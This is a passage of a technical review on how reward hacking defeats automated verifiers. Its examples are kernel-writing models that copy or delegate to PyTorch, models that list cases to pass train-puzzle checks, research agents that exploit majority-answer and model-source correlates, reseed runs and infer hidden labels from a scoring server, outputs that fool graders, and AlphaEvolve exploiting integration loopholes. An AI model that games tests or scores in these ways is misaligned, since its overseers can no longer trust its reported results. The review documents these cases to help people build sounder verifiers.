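*Kevin*'s scoring rule rewards copying the reference more than writing a slow kernel. A correct program earns 0.3 points plus its speedup, so a copy, with a speedup of 1, earns 1.3 points, while a genuine kernel that runs at half the speed of PyTorch earns 0.8. GRPO magnifies the effect for a weak model. If 15 of 16 answers to a task fail and one copies the reference, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small its reward, compared with 1 for each successful answer when half of the answers succeed equally well.

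The *Kevin* team switched to a stronger starting model with 32 billion parameters, which could write correct kernels often enough to earn rewards without cheating. This helped, but on tasks with several operations the stronger model sometimes rewrote only the easy ones, such as ReLU, and left the convolution, which offered most of the potential gain, in PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's neural-network operations or contained the Python keywords needed for a fallback or an empty class. Such rules take little compute and can be applied to every attempt, but they check only the program's text. They reject some legitimate code that uses the same keywords, and they miss kernels that run but do nothing useful.

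Woo, Zhu and colleagues (*TritonRL*, 2026) found many kernels of that last type. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write in Triton, a simpler language than CUDA for GPU kernels. In a typical fake, the Triton code only copies data from one array to another while PyTorch does the matrix multiplication. The library check used by Hari and colleagues would not flag such a program, because the copying kernel runs and appears in the profiler's record.

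Woo and colleagues therefore added two checks. The first inspects the code automatically to confirm that the program calls its Triton kernel and to look for PyTorch operations. In the second, a large language model judges whether the kernel does the essential part of the task. A program that fails either check gets no reward. They also capped the reward for speed at 2×, mainly to keep extreme values from destabilising the training. As a useful side effect, a false speedup of 100× gets no more reward than a real one of 2×, but the cap also removes any incentive to go beyond 2×.

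The table gives the share of KernelBench tasks on which each model produced at least one correct program in ten attempts, before and after these checks. AutoTriton is an earlier model trained with simpler rules.

| Model | Level 1, output test only | Level 1, with added checks | Level 2, output test only | Level 2, with added checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 73% | 63% | 65% | 14% |
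| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
| TritonRL, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| TritonRL, taught by GPT-OSS 120B, with varied input shapes | 88% | 88% | 37% | 28% |

On single operations, the training seems to have worked, since the added checks reject almost nothing that TritonRL writes. On sequences of operations (Level 2), the checks still lower the pass rate of one version of TritonRL from 77% to 23%. The rates for general models without this training fall just as sharply, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of delegation to PyTorch. A model or a person would also naturally delegate the parts of a task that are hard to write by hand.

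There is a good case for allowing programs that rely on library calls. NVIDIA's engineers have spent years tuning their libraries, and a program that arranges library calls better than the reference does can save its users time. msuiche's agent built its legitimate eigensolver around an NVIDIA library routine. A custom kernel for one of the solver's steps passed every test but took 123.7 milliseconds on a workload that the final version handled in 112 to 114. SOL-ExecBench also accepts solutions based on NVIDIA's libraries, and Hari and colleagues describe the library-only programs they excluded as functionally valid. For someone who wants faster code, the higher figure of 2.28× for GPT-5-mini may be more relevant.

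Banning library calls makes sense when the aim is to measure or train the skill of writing kernels, or to produce open replacements for closed libraries, as Hari and colleagues wanted. In RLVR a ban is nearly essential, since giving full reward for calling PyTorch does little to teach a model anything else. A ban is unnecessary when searching for code to deploy, because a plain copy of the reference has a speedup of 1 and ranks below any real improvement, and a faster arrangement of library calls is a useful result. The builder should state in the task which libraries a program may call, and report library-only solutions separately so that readers can choose which speedup they need.

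## Scoring labels: matches that do not show the task was done

An agent can return the right numbers without writing a kernel by calling a library routine. Labels are easier to match without doing the task. A label is a single word, number or yes-or-no verdict, while a kernel's output may contain millions of numbers, which are hard to get right by accident. With two equally common labels, guessing is right half the time.

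Consider a program that has to label photographs as showing a wolf or a dog. It can score well without recognising either animal:

- It stores the file name of each test photograph together with its label, so it has listed the cases instead of finding a rule.
- It looks for snow, because most of the wolf photographs come from winter. Snow is an irrelevant correlate of the label.
- It answers "canine" every time, and a lenient grader counts that as a match.
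- Its developer tries thousands of versions on the same test photographs and keeps the one that happens to fit them best. The test set has in effect become training data.

Testing on new photographs from the same source would catch a model that stored file names or fit the labels by luck, but not one that detects snow or one that passed because the grader was lenient.

### Listing the cases

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied listing using puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, gives each train's direction, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

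Several rules may fit, and there are many ways to write each one, so the verifier can't simply compare the answer with a model solution. It uses an extensional check instead, which applies the answer to the listed trains and tests two conditions:

- Completeness: the answer and the facts about the trains together imply that every eastbound train goes east.
- Consistency: they do not imply that any westbound train goes east.

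The answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" meets both conditions, although it only copies the labels from the question and gives no direction for a third train. The prompt asked for the pattern in the trains' attributes, so the list fails the task as stated, but the extensional check does not distinguish a list from a rule.

The renaming test can. The verifier gives every train and car a new name, leaves the colours and other attributes alone, and applies the same answer to the renamed puzzle. Here train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule about red cars still sends t1 east and doesn't send t2 east. The list fails because the puzzle no longer contains a train0. In general, if Φ is a one-to-one renaming of the objects in a puzzle T, an answer H is a shortcut when

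H is complete and consistent on T, but not on Φ(T)

The test needs only the final answer, so it works on closed models, and it takes almost no extra compute because the model doesn't have to answer again. It also catches answers that list the trains indirectly. On one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has the car car0_1 or another named car, up to car10_1. Naming a train's car is another way of naming the train, so this answer is a list even though it looks like a general rule.

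Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, and each model answered each puzzle once. They counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The table shows some of the models. Its counts come from the detailed results and differ from these totals by one or two.

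| Model | Solved with a real rule, hardest five levels | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

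GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, accounts for nearly three quarters of the shortcuts. Without it, the numbers still increase with difficulty, from 4 to 128.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never fell back on a list even though they solved almost none of the hardest puzzles, which is decent evidence that difficulty alone doesn't lead to listing. However, Helff and colleagues presumed how OpenAI's models were trained, and about half the answers from the Ministral models, another group without shortcuts, weren't valid logic. RLVR doesn't always lead to listing either, since OLMo-3 32B had RLVR training and produced no lists. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

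To test whether the verifier causes the listing, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the extensional check and the other from the renaming test, and everything else was the same. In the run trained on the extensional check, both measures rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional reward kept rising while the reward under the renaming test levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the run trained on the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero. With only one run per verifier, some of the difference could be chance, but a gap that large that kept growing is unlikely to be noise.

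Zhang's models, by contrast, did not learn to exploit their leaky programming tests, probably because those leaks differed from task to task, while a list works on every train puzzle. But the two experiments also used different models, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

This evidence comes from one family of puzzles, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether it carries over to other kinds of reasoning. The renaming test can also miss answers that only list the trains. An answer could describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes, such as "a train with a short red car and a long blue one", and join the descriptions with "or". This list would still pass because renaming the trains doesn't change their attributes. Testing it on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would expose it.

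### Predicting the label from a correlate

A simple way to check whether labels correlate with irrelevant features is to hide the part of the task that should matter and see whether the labels are still predictable. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question, only the choices.

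| Test | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |

TruthfulQA v2 was supposed to remove a shortcut. In the original, which had four choices per question, picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The revision left only one wrong choice, which may have made the remaining differences easier to exploit. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four choices to ten by adding wrong answers that a language model wrote, and these seem to be recognisable as a group.

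These figures are lower limits on how much the choices reveal about the answer, since a better classifier might find more. They don't show that a model given the question ignores it. But a search that keeps whatever scores highest does not favor the intended method over a shortcut that scores equally well.

AI agents at Anthropic found correlates of this kind while doing research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for that of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. All the labels were binary. The strong model had to decide which of two chat replies was better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was right, or whether a piece of code was right.

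The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares the trained strong model with its weak teacher and with the same strong model trained on true labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

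On the mathematics data, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to each problem was often right. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent then skipped the teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer. On the coding data, agents grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct code. The researchers had collected solutions from several models to avoid a bias towards one model's style, but this made a solution's source a clue to its correctness. Agents also got labels by writing and running tests for the code.

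The labels obtained this way may be accurate, but they show nothing about learning from a weak teacher. Someone supervising a system more capable than themselves can't count on having several candidate answers whose majority is usually right.

Wen and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts. They balanced right and wrong code at every level of difficulty so that difficulty would not predict the label. They also added out-of-distribution tests, which use different kinds of questions from the training data. The mathematics test used problems from AIME, an American competition, and the coding test used harder problems from the same collection. Methods that exploited the correlates also did well on these tests.

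This probably happened because the new questions did not change how the data was constructed. The most frequent answer to a competition problem can still be right, and a model that writes better code than others on medium problems will often do so on hard ones. An out-of-distribution test catches a shortcut only if it changes whatever the shortcut relies on. To catch the coding shortcut, for example, the test would need solutions from different models, or equal shares of right and wrong code from each model.

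The majority-answer shortcut doesn't explain the headline figure of 0.97. That figure comes from the chat data, which Wen and colleagues chose for the search because it resisted such tricks, and Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected.

### Consulting the test set too often

A different weakness of the figure is that the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and every score revealed something about the test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run), kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Some agents also inferred hidden labels from the scores.

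A rough calculation shows how much luck alone can add. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model's true accuracy is 75%. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The best of 100 equally good models will on average score about 2.5 standard errors too high, or 3.4 points. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, that adds 0.17 to the PGR without any improvement in the method. This assumes that the models make independent errors. Models that differ only in their seed share many errors, so picking the best seed would inflate the score by less.

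Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With higher limits, the agents were more careful with their submissions but still used the same tricks.

Results on new datasets are better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding, where they could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and that the coding figure was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much poorer for code.

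A production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gave a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the gain was small because they used a simple way of getting preferences out of the larger model. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, so the 0.97 method has apparently not been tried at that scale. The results suggest that the agents found at least one method much better than the human baseline, but that 0.97 is not a figure to expect on other data.

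Chen, Wen and Kirchner made the score harder to game in a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. They received a score for three to five benchmarks at once, and each behaviour also had a benchmark they didn't know about.

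For each visible benchmark, the scoring server calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on two others has an ordinary average of 30% but a geometric mean of zero.

Chen and colleagues then tested teams of agents that each had only one benchmark. One team worked on hidden instructions and closed 70.9% of the gap on its benchmark, but its winning method achieved −11.9% and 2.0% on two other benchmarks for the same behaviour. Three other teams trained models to refuse harmful requests, each with a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods had almost no average effect on the measures they hadn't optimised.

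With several benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Some hidden benchmarks are weaker tests than others. The one for power seeking consists of unseen games from the same collection as the visible ones, much like the splits that failed to expose shortcuts in the April study. The researchers also used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they had another AI system invent new scenarios for a final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every behaviour in that test.

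A monitor, itself a Claude model, flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had rescored the same model, hoping for a luckier result. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its behaviour. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

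When answers are free text, the verifier needs a rule for whether answers such as "about 300 km" and "300 kilometres" match. A strict rule rejects many right answers, and a looser one usually accepts some wrong ones.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured both kinds of grading error on five AI systems' answers to general-knowledge questions. Human annotators checked 400 of the answers against the facts. In the table, the lenient error is the average score a grader gives to wrong answers, and the strict error is the average shortfall from full marks on right ones. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, these are the false-accept and false-reject rates.

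| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identical to a reference | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Answer contains a reference | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Language model, yes-or-no verdict | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Feng and colleagues developed FactForm, a grader that accepts answers that match a reference and compares the rest with facts from Wikipedia. It retrieves the facts using only the question, so a plausible wrong answer can't influence the search. FactForm has the lowest average of the two errors, which was the study's main criterion. But the yes-or-no verdict may be better for a search that keeps the best of many candidates, because its lenient error is less than half of FactForm's.

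Faulty references cause some of the strict errors. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers that the dataset's own labels marked as wrong were factually correct.

For numerical answers, lenient matching may come from a tolerance. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers for mathematical answers, including one that allows a relative difference of 0.0001. If the right answer is 10,000, the permitted difference is

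0.0001 × 10,000 = 1

so the checker accepts 10,001. For a right answer of 9,000 the permitted difference is only 0.9, and 9,001 fails. In Xin's tests, this checker accepted every answer that was off by one from 10,000 upward and none below. The other three checkers rejected them all.

The checker accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers across the whole test. This average is misleading because it only reflects the share of large numbers in the test. The same checker would look perfect on a problem set about small numbers and useless on one about populations. Comparing whole numbers exactly removes the problem.

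Xin found these errors with a method similar to the renaming test. Helff and colleagues change the puzzle in a way that should not affect a correct rule, while Xin changes the answer. A checker should accept changes that preserve the answer's meaning, such as adding a full stop, and reject changes that alter it, such as adding 1, so Xin can identify false rejects and false accepts without a human judge. Two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites that preserved meaning, mostly because of spaces and punctuation.

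Language models used as graders often lean towards acceptance. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. Where a point was missing, the answer often had a sentence about something closely related instead. Claude gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and denied credit for 0.1% of the points that were present.

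Its total scores still correlated at 0.92 with the true totals, so a builder who looked only at the correlation would miss the bias. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, which suggests that rewriting a few lines could prevent many of the errors.

On MATH-500, one language-model verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. In contrast, a language model in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, disagreed with human raters mainly by being too strict. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. Since 28% of the answers were wrong and 72% were right, it accepted 3.2% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of right ones.

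When matching is easy, both error rates can be very low. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with an exact rule on 70,431 answers to math questions with whole-number solutions. GPT-5 was more lenient than the rule on 0.50% of the answers and stricter on 0.19%.

Graders do much better when they have the right answer to compare with. Chandak and colleagues tested this on difficult mathematics problems using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with a reference answer. Grading based on a multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

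A grader that uses a reference also depends on that reference being right. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five language models marked physics answers. Without a reference, they sometimes gave credit to wrong answers that looked plausible, and supplying the correct solution exposed the flaws. When the supplied solution contained a small deliberate error, there were five questions on which all five models gave zero to an answer that a human had given full marks.

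These error rates were measured on fixed sets of answers and can be much higher when a model has learned to tailor its answers to the grader. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols, such as a colon, or stock openings with no answer raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In one training run with a vulnerable grader, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

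Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics with a rule-based checker. Adding a small language model to review only the answers the rules had rejected raised the Qwen model's average score on six tests from 55.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning the small model reduced its grading errors on a fixed set of answers, but the Qwen model learned to fool it, and the best score in that run was 55.6. A builder therefore has to test a grader on nonsense, empty answers and the outputs of the model in training, as well as on ordinary mistakes.

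### Partial credit for scientific labels

Many scientific labels, such as cell types, form a hierarchy, so an answer can be nearly right. To annotate cell types, biologists measure which genes are active in individual cells, group similar cells into clusters and label each cluster with a type. A CD4+ T cell is a kind of T cell, which is a kind of lymphocyte. The Cell Ontology, a standard catalogue, records these relations.

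Several developers of AI systems for this task use an agreement score with partial credit. In *scHilda*, a label scores 1 if it is identical to the reference or an exact synonym, 0.5 if it names a close relative, and 0 if it names a cell from a different major lineage. Calling a CD4+ T cell a CD8+ T cell, a type that kills infected cells, scores 0.5. A dataset's score is the average over its clusters.

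Suppose a dataset has five clusters of CD4+ T cells and five of CD8+ T cells. A program that answers "CD4+ T cell" every time scores

(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.75

although it can't tell the two types apart. A program that identifies seven clusters exactly and puts three in the wrong lineage scores 0.70. Whether the first program is better depends on what the biologist needs. It would be adequate for counting T cells, but useless for comparing the two types.

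Other systems award partial credit differently:

- *CellTypeAgent* (2025) gives half a point for the right broad category, such as "stromal cell" for a fibroblast, a cell that builds connective tissue.
- *scPilot* (2026) gives half a point for a parent or child term in the catalogue. By this rule "T cell" earns half a point for a CD4+ T cell, while "CD8+ T cell" earns nothing.
- *CellTypeAI* gives two points out of three for the right general category at the wrong level of detail. Its developers wanted to penalise vague labels, but a vague label earns a larger share of the maximum than under the half-point rules.
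- *SC-Arena* (2026) has a language model award up to five points. Its instructions put synonyms and ancestors of the right type in the same band, so "lymphocyte" could earn as much for a CD4+ T cell as a true synonym.

Partial credit makes sense because human annotators choose different levels of detail, and an all-or-nothing rule would reject a correct label that is more specific than theirs. Confusing two kinds of T cell is also a smaller mistake than confusing a T cell with a fibroblast. But scores under different rules aren't comparable, and a search can raise any of them by giving safe, broad answers. Reporting exact matches separately would show whether broad answers had raised a score, as would reporting the score of a program that names only broad types.

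Partial credit can also hide how little a label depends on the item. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini judged how likely it was that flaws in published studies had distorted their results. It agreed exactly with the human consensus on 64.5% of the judgments. When "low" and "probably low" counted as a match, agreement rose to 91.4%. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was only 0.241 in the environmental-health study even with these partial matches. The usual formula is

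κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the partial matches reduce the scale to two labels, low and high, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 89%. A rater who ignored the studies but used the two labels in the right proportions would then do nearly as well as GPT-5-mini.

That comparison may be too harsh, because κ is unstable when almost all the labels are the same. The two human reviewers agreed on 97.5% of the partial matches, yet their κ was also very low. GPT-5-mini's agreement was 0.910 when measured with Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to the imbalance. A test set with more studies at high risk of bias would be a better test than either statistic, because a rater who always answered "probably low" would fail it.

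## Scoring mathematical constructions and scientific models

For some tasks, the verifier has no right answer to compare with, so it has to compute a score from the candidate itself. A mathematician may want the densest arrangement of spheres without knowing how dense it can be, and an ecologist may want a formula that predicts wildfires better than the current one. For a construction, the verifier checks conditions, such as that no spheres overlap, and measures the quantity to maximise. For a scientific model, it compares predictions with data and reduces the errors to one number. Any approximation in these calculations can inflate the score, and the result may be mistaken for a discovery because nobody knows the best possible score.

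### Scores better than the possible

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, on 67 mathematical problems. In most runs, it evolved programs that search for a construction, and each program received the score of the best construction it found in a fixed time. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved several. Some candidates also exploited loopholes in the scoring code, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon".

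This happened on the first problem they attempted, which was to find a non-negative function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x)·f(x + t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)²

The ratio measures how much f overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. Computers usually estimate integrals from samples, so the estimate of one integral can miss a narrow spike between two sample points while the estimate of another includes it. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly well.

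The scores could be recognised as impossible because mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411. Like the hardware limit on a kernel's speed, this bound can be used to detect only false results that exceed it. The best known function scored about 0.37, so a false score of 0.39 would have looked like a new record.

Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. Every integral then becomes a finite sum. The overlap changes linearly between consecutive multiples of that width, so checking the shifts at those multiples covers all the others. The restriction seems to do little harm, since step functions improved the known bounds on several related problems.

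A similar problem arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the verifier tests it only at some points. The function (x − 0.5)² − 0.01 is positive at every whole number but negative between 0.4 and 0.6. A finer grid would detect this dip, but a search can produce a function with a narrower one.

An exact calculation can also measure the wrong thing. The aim of one problem about sets of numbers was to find how a certain minimum grows as the sets get larger. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that slightly beat the best known growth rate. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would become negligible for very large ones.

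### A worked case: triangles in graphs

A graph is a set of points with edges between some pairs of them. Its edge density is the share of pairs that have an edge, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs do. Mathematicians already know the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

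Each candidate consisted of 100 graphs. The verifier plotted each graph's two densities as a point, connected neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area under the lines. AlphaEvolve had to minimise this area, and it soon produced candidates with a smaller area than the one under the true curve.

Two graphs are enough to reproduce the error. The first divides the vertices into two equal groups and has every edge between the groups, which gives an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles. The second does the same with three equal groups, which gives an edge density of 2/3 and a triangle density of 2/9. Each graph has the lowest triangle density possible at its edge density. At an edge density of 7/12, halfway between them, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119 because the true curve bulges above the line.

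The repaired verifier assumes only what is provable about the gaps. Removing edges cannot create triangles, so the minimum to the left of a known point is no higher than at that point. Adding edges raises the triangle density at most three times as fast as the edge density. The verifier therefore draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with slope 3 to the right, and measures the area that lies under all of these lines. For edge densities between 1/2 and 2/3, the two methods give these areas:

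| Candidate | Straight lines | Provable bounds | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two graphs above | 0.0185 | 0.0288 | 0.0194 |
| The same two and an optimal graph at 7/12 | 0.0192 | 0.0243 | 0.0194 |

With straight lines, adding a good graph worsens the score, so the scoring favors leaving it out. The provable bounds make the same graph improve the score, and they prevent any candidate from scoring below the true minimum. After this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. The conservative score undervalues candidates with few graphs, but this error shrinks as they fill the gaps.

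### Exact and interval arithmetic

Even a verifier that checks every condition will accept some wrong constructions if it has a tolerance for rounding error in correct ones.

Exact arithmetic stores numbers as whole numbers or fractions, so it needs no tolerance. Georgiev and colleagues needed it to count how often points lie on lines, since a point that misses a line by a trillionth doesn't count. They restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements of points and lines don't meet these restrictions, so the search cannot find them.

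Exact calculations are also slow. For a problem in Fourier analysis, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they describe as leaky, with a slower, exact one that used fractions. A builder can screen candidates with the fast verifier, then run the exact one on any candidate before it becomes a template for others.

Interval arithmetic is often a practical compromise. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds outwards at every step, so the true value always lies between them. Suppose two spheres of radius 1 must not overlap, so their centres must be at least 2 apart. Bounds of 2.0001 and 2.0003 on the distance prove that the spheres don't overlap, and bounds of 1.9997 and 1.9999 prove that they do. If the bounds are 1.9999 and 2.0001, the verifier has to leave the case undecided or calculate with more digits.

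More digits won't help if the spheres touch exactly, because every interval will then contain 2. Exact contact is common in record constructions, which leave no room to spare. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 non-overlapping spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. The search minimised the total overlap, and once this was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The result is a list of points with whole-number coordinates. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking it takes 0.62 seconds.

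A tiny error alone doesn't prove that an exact solution exists. The equation x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0 has no real solution, but x = 0 satisfies it to within 10⁻¹⁰. Georgiev and colleagues searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points that represent a whole sphere in a precise sense. They accepted a design if its error was below 10⁻⁸. They found designs of several new sizes but call them high-precision candidates. They suggest that Arb, a library for interval arithmetic, could help certify that exact designs lie nearby.

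Some numerical weaknesses are easier to avoid by restricting the problem than to fix with more precise calculation. In a problem about infinite cylinders that must all touch one another, nearly parallel cylinders could wrongly pass the check because of numerical inaccuracies, so Georgiev and colleagues required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100. In a problem about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, by contrast, the model used the verifier's tolerance to comply, writing a program that kept the stack inside the limit by twice that tolerance.

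### Constructions that explain nothing

Arithmetic can show that a construction meets its conditions, but not that it is interesting. Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, encountered this problem when they used OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, to search for bijections. A bijection pairs the members of two sets one to one. Any two sets of equal size have one, but mathematicians want a rule that explains why the sizes are equal.

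The verifier averaged three shares: how much of the target set the program reached, how many of its outputs were distinct, and how many belonged to the target set. On one problem both sets had 14 members, and the best program reached 13 of the targets. Its score was therefore

(13/14 + 13/14 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.95

A program scores 1 if it lists both sets and pairs their members in order. Models wrote such programs, which is like listing the trains instead of finding a rule. Brown and colleagues forbade the trick in the prompt and told a language-model judge to give it zero, which worked. But on another problem, the system wrote a program that searched the possible outputs for one with the required property, and it scored almost perfectly even though any mathematician would have rejected it.

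The judge also rated how simple and illuminating each program was, but its repeated ratings of the same program covered the whole range from worst to best, so a top rating could easily be luck. Brown and colleagues found no good weight for these ratings. Pathological programs survived when the weight was low, and random variation in the ratings misdirected the search when it was high.

They recommend using language models to filter out programs that cheat, but not to score the rest. This is sensible because "does this program list both sets?" is a much narrower question than "is this program illuminating?". A filter can still make random mistakes, so the builder should at least store the first verdict on each program and reuse it rather than asking again.

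### When an average hides damage

The score of a scientific model is usually an average over many places, patients or experiments. In this invented example, a new wildfire model is better than the old one on average, but worse in the two regions that burn most:

| Region | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savanna (burns often) | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Boreal forest (burns often) | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
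| Desert (seldom burns) | 0.50 | 0.66 | +0.16 |
| Farmland (seldom burns) | 0.55 | 0.64 | +0.09 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.665 | +0.015 |

Other ways of combining the scores don't necessarily help. The geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used to stop their agents from neglecting a benchmark, rises here from 0.64 to 0.66. Even the worst regional score rises, from 0.50 to 0.60. The verifier can detect the damage only by comparing each region's score with its earlier one.

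An average score can rise even though the score on every group of cases falls, if the candidate can influence which cases count. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on 100 easy cases and 0.40 on 100 hard ones, for an average of 0.60. A new version scores 0.78 on the easy cases but crashes on half of the hard ones, and it scores 0.38 on the rest. If the verifier leaves out the crashes, the average rises to (78 + 19)/150 ≈ 0.65, but if it counts each crash as zero, the average falls to (78 + 19)/200 ≈ 0.49.

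In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 the task of improving the fire component of the Ecosystem Demography model, which simulates the world's vegetation. The agent had to find a single formula that used inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, without referring to named regions or coordinates. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, so the agent could easily raise the global score by lowering the predictions, even though this could make them less accurate in forests that do burn.

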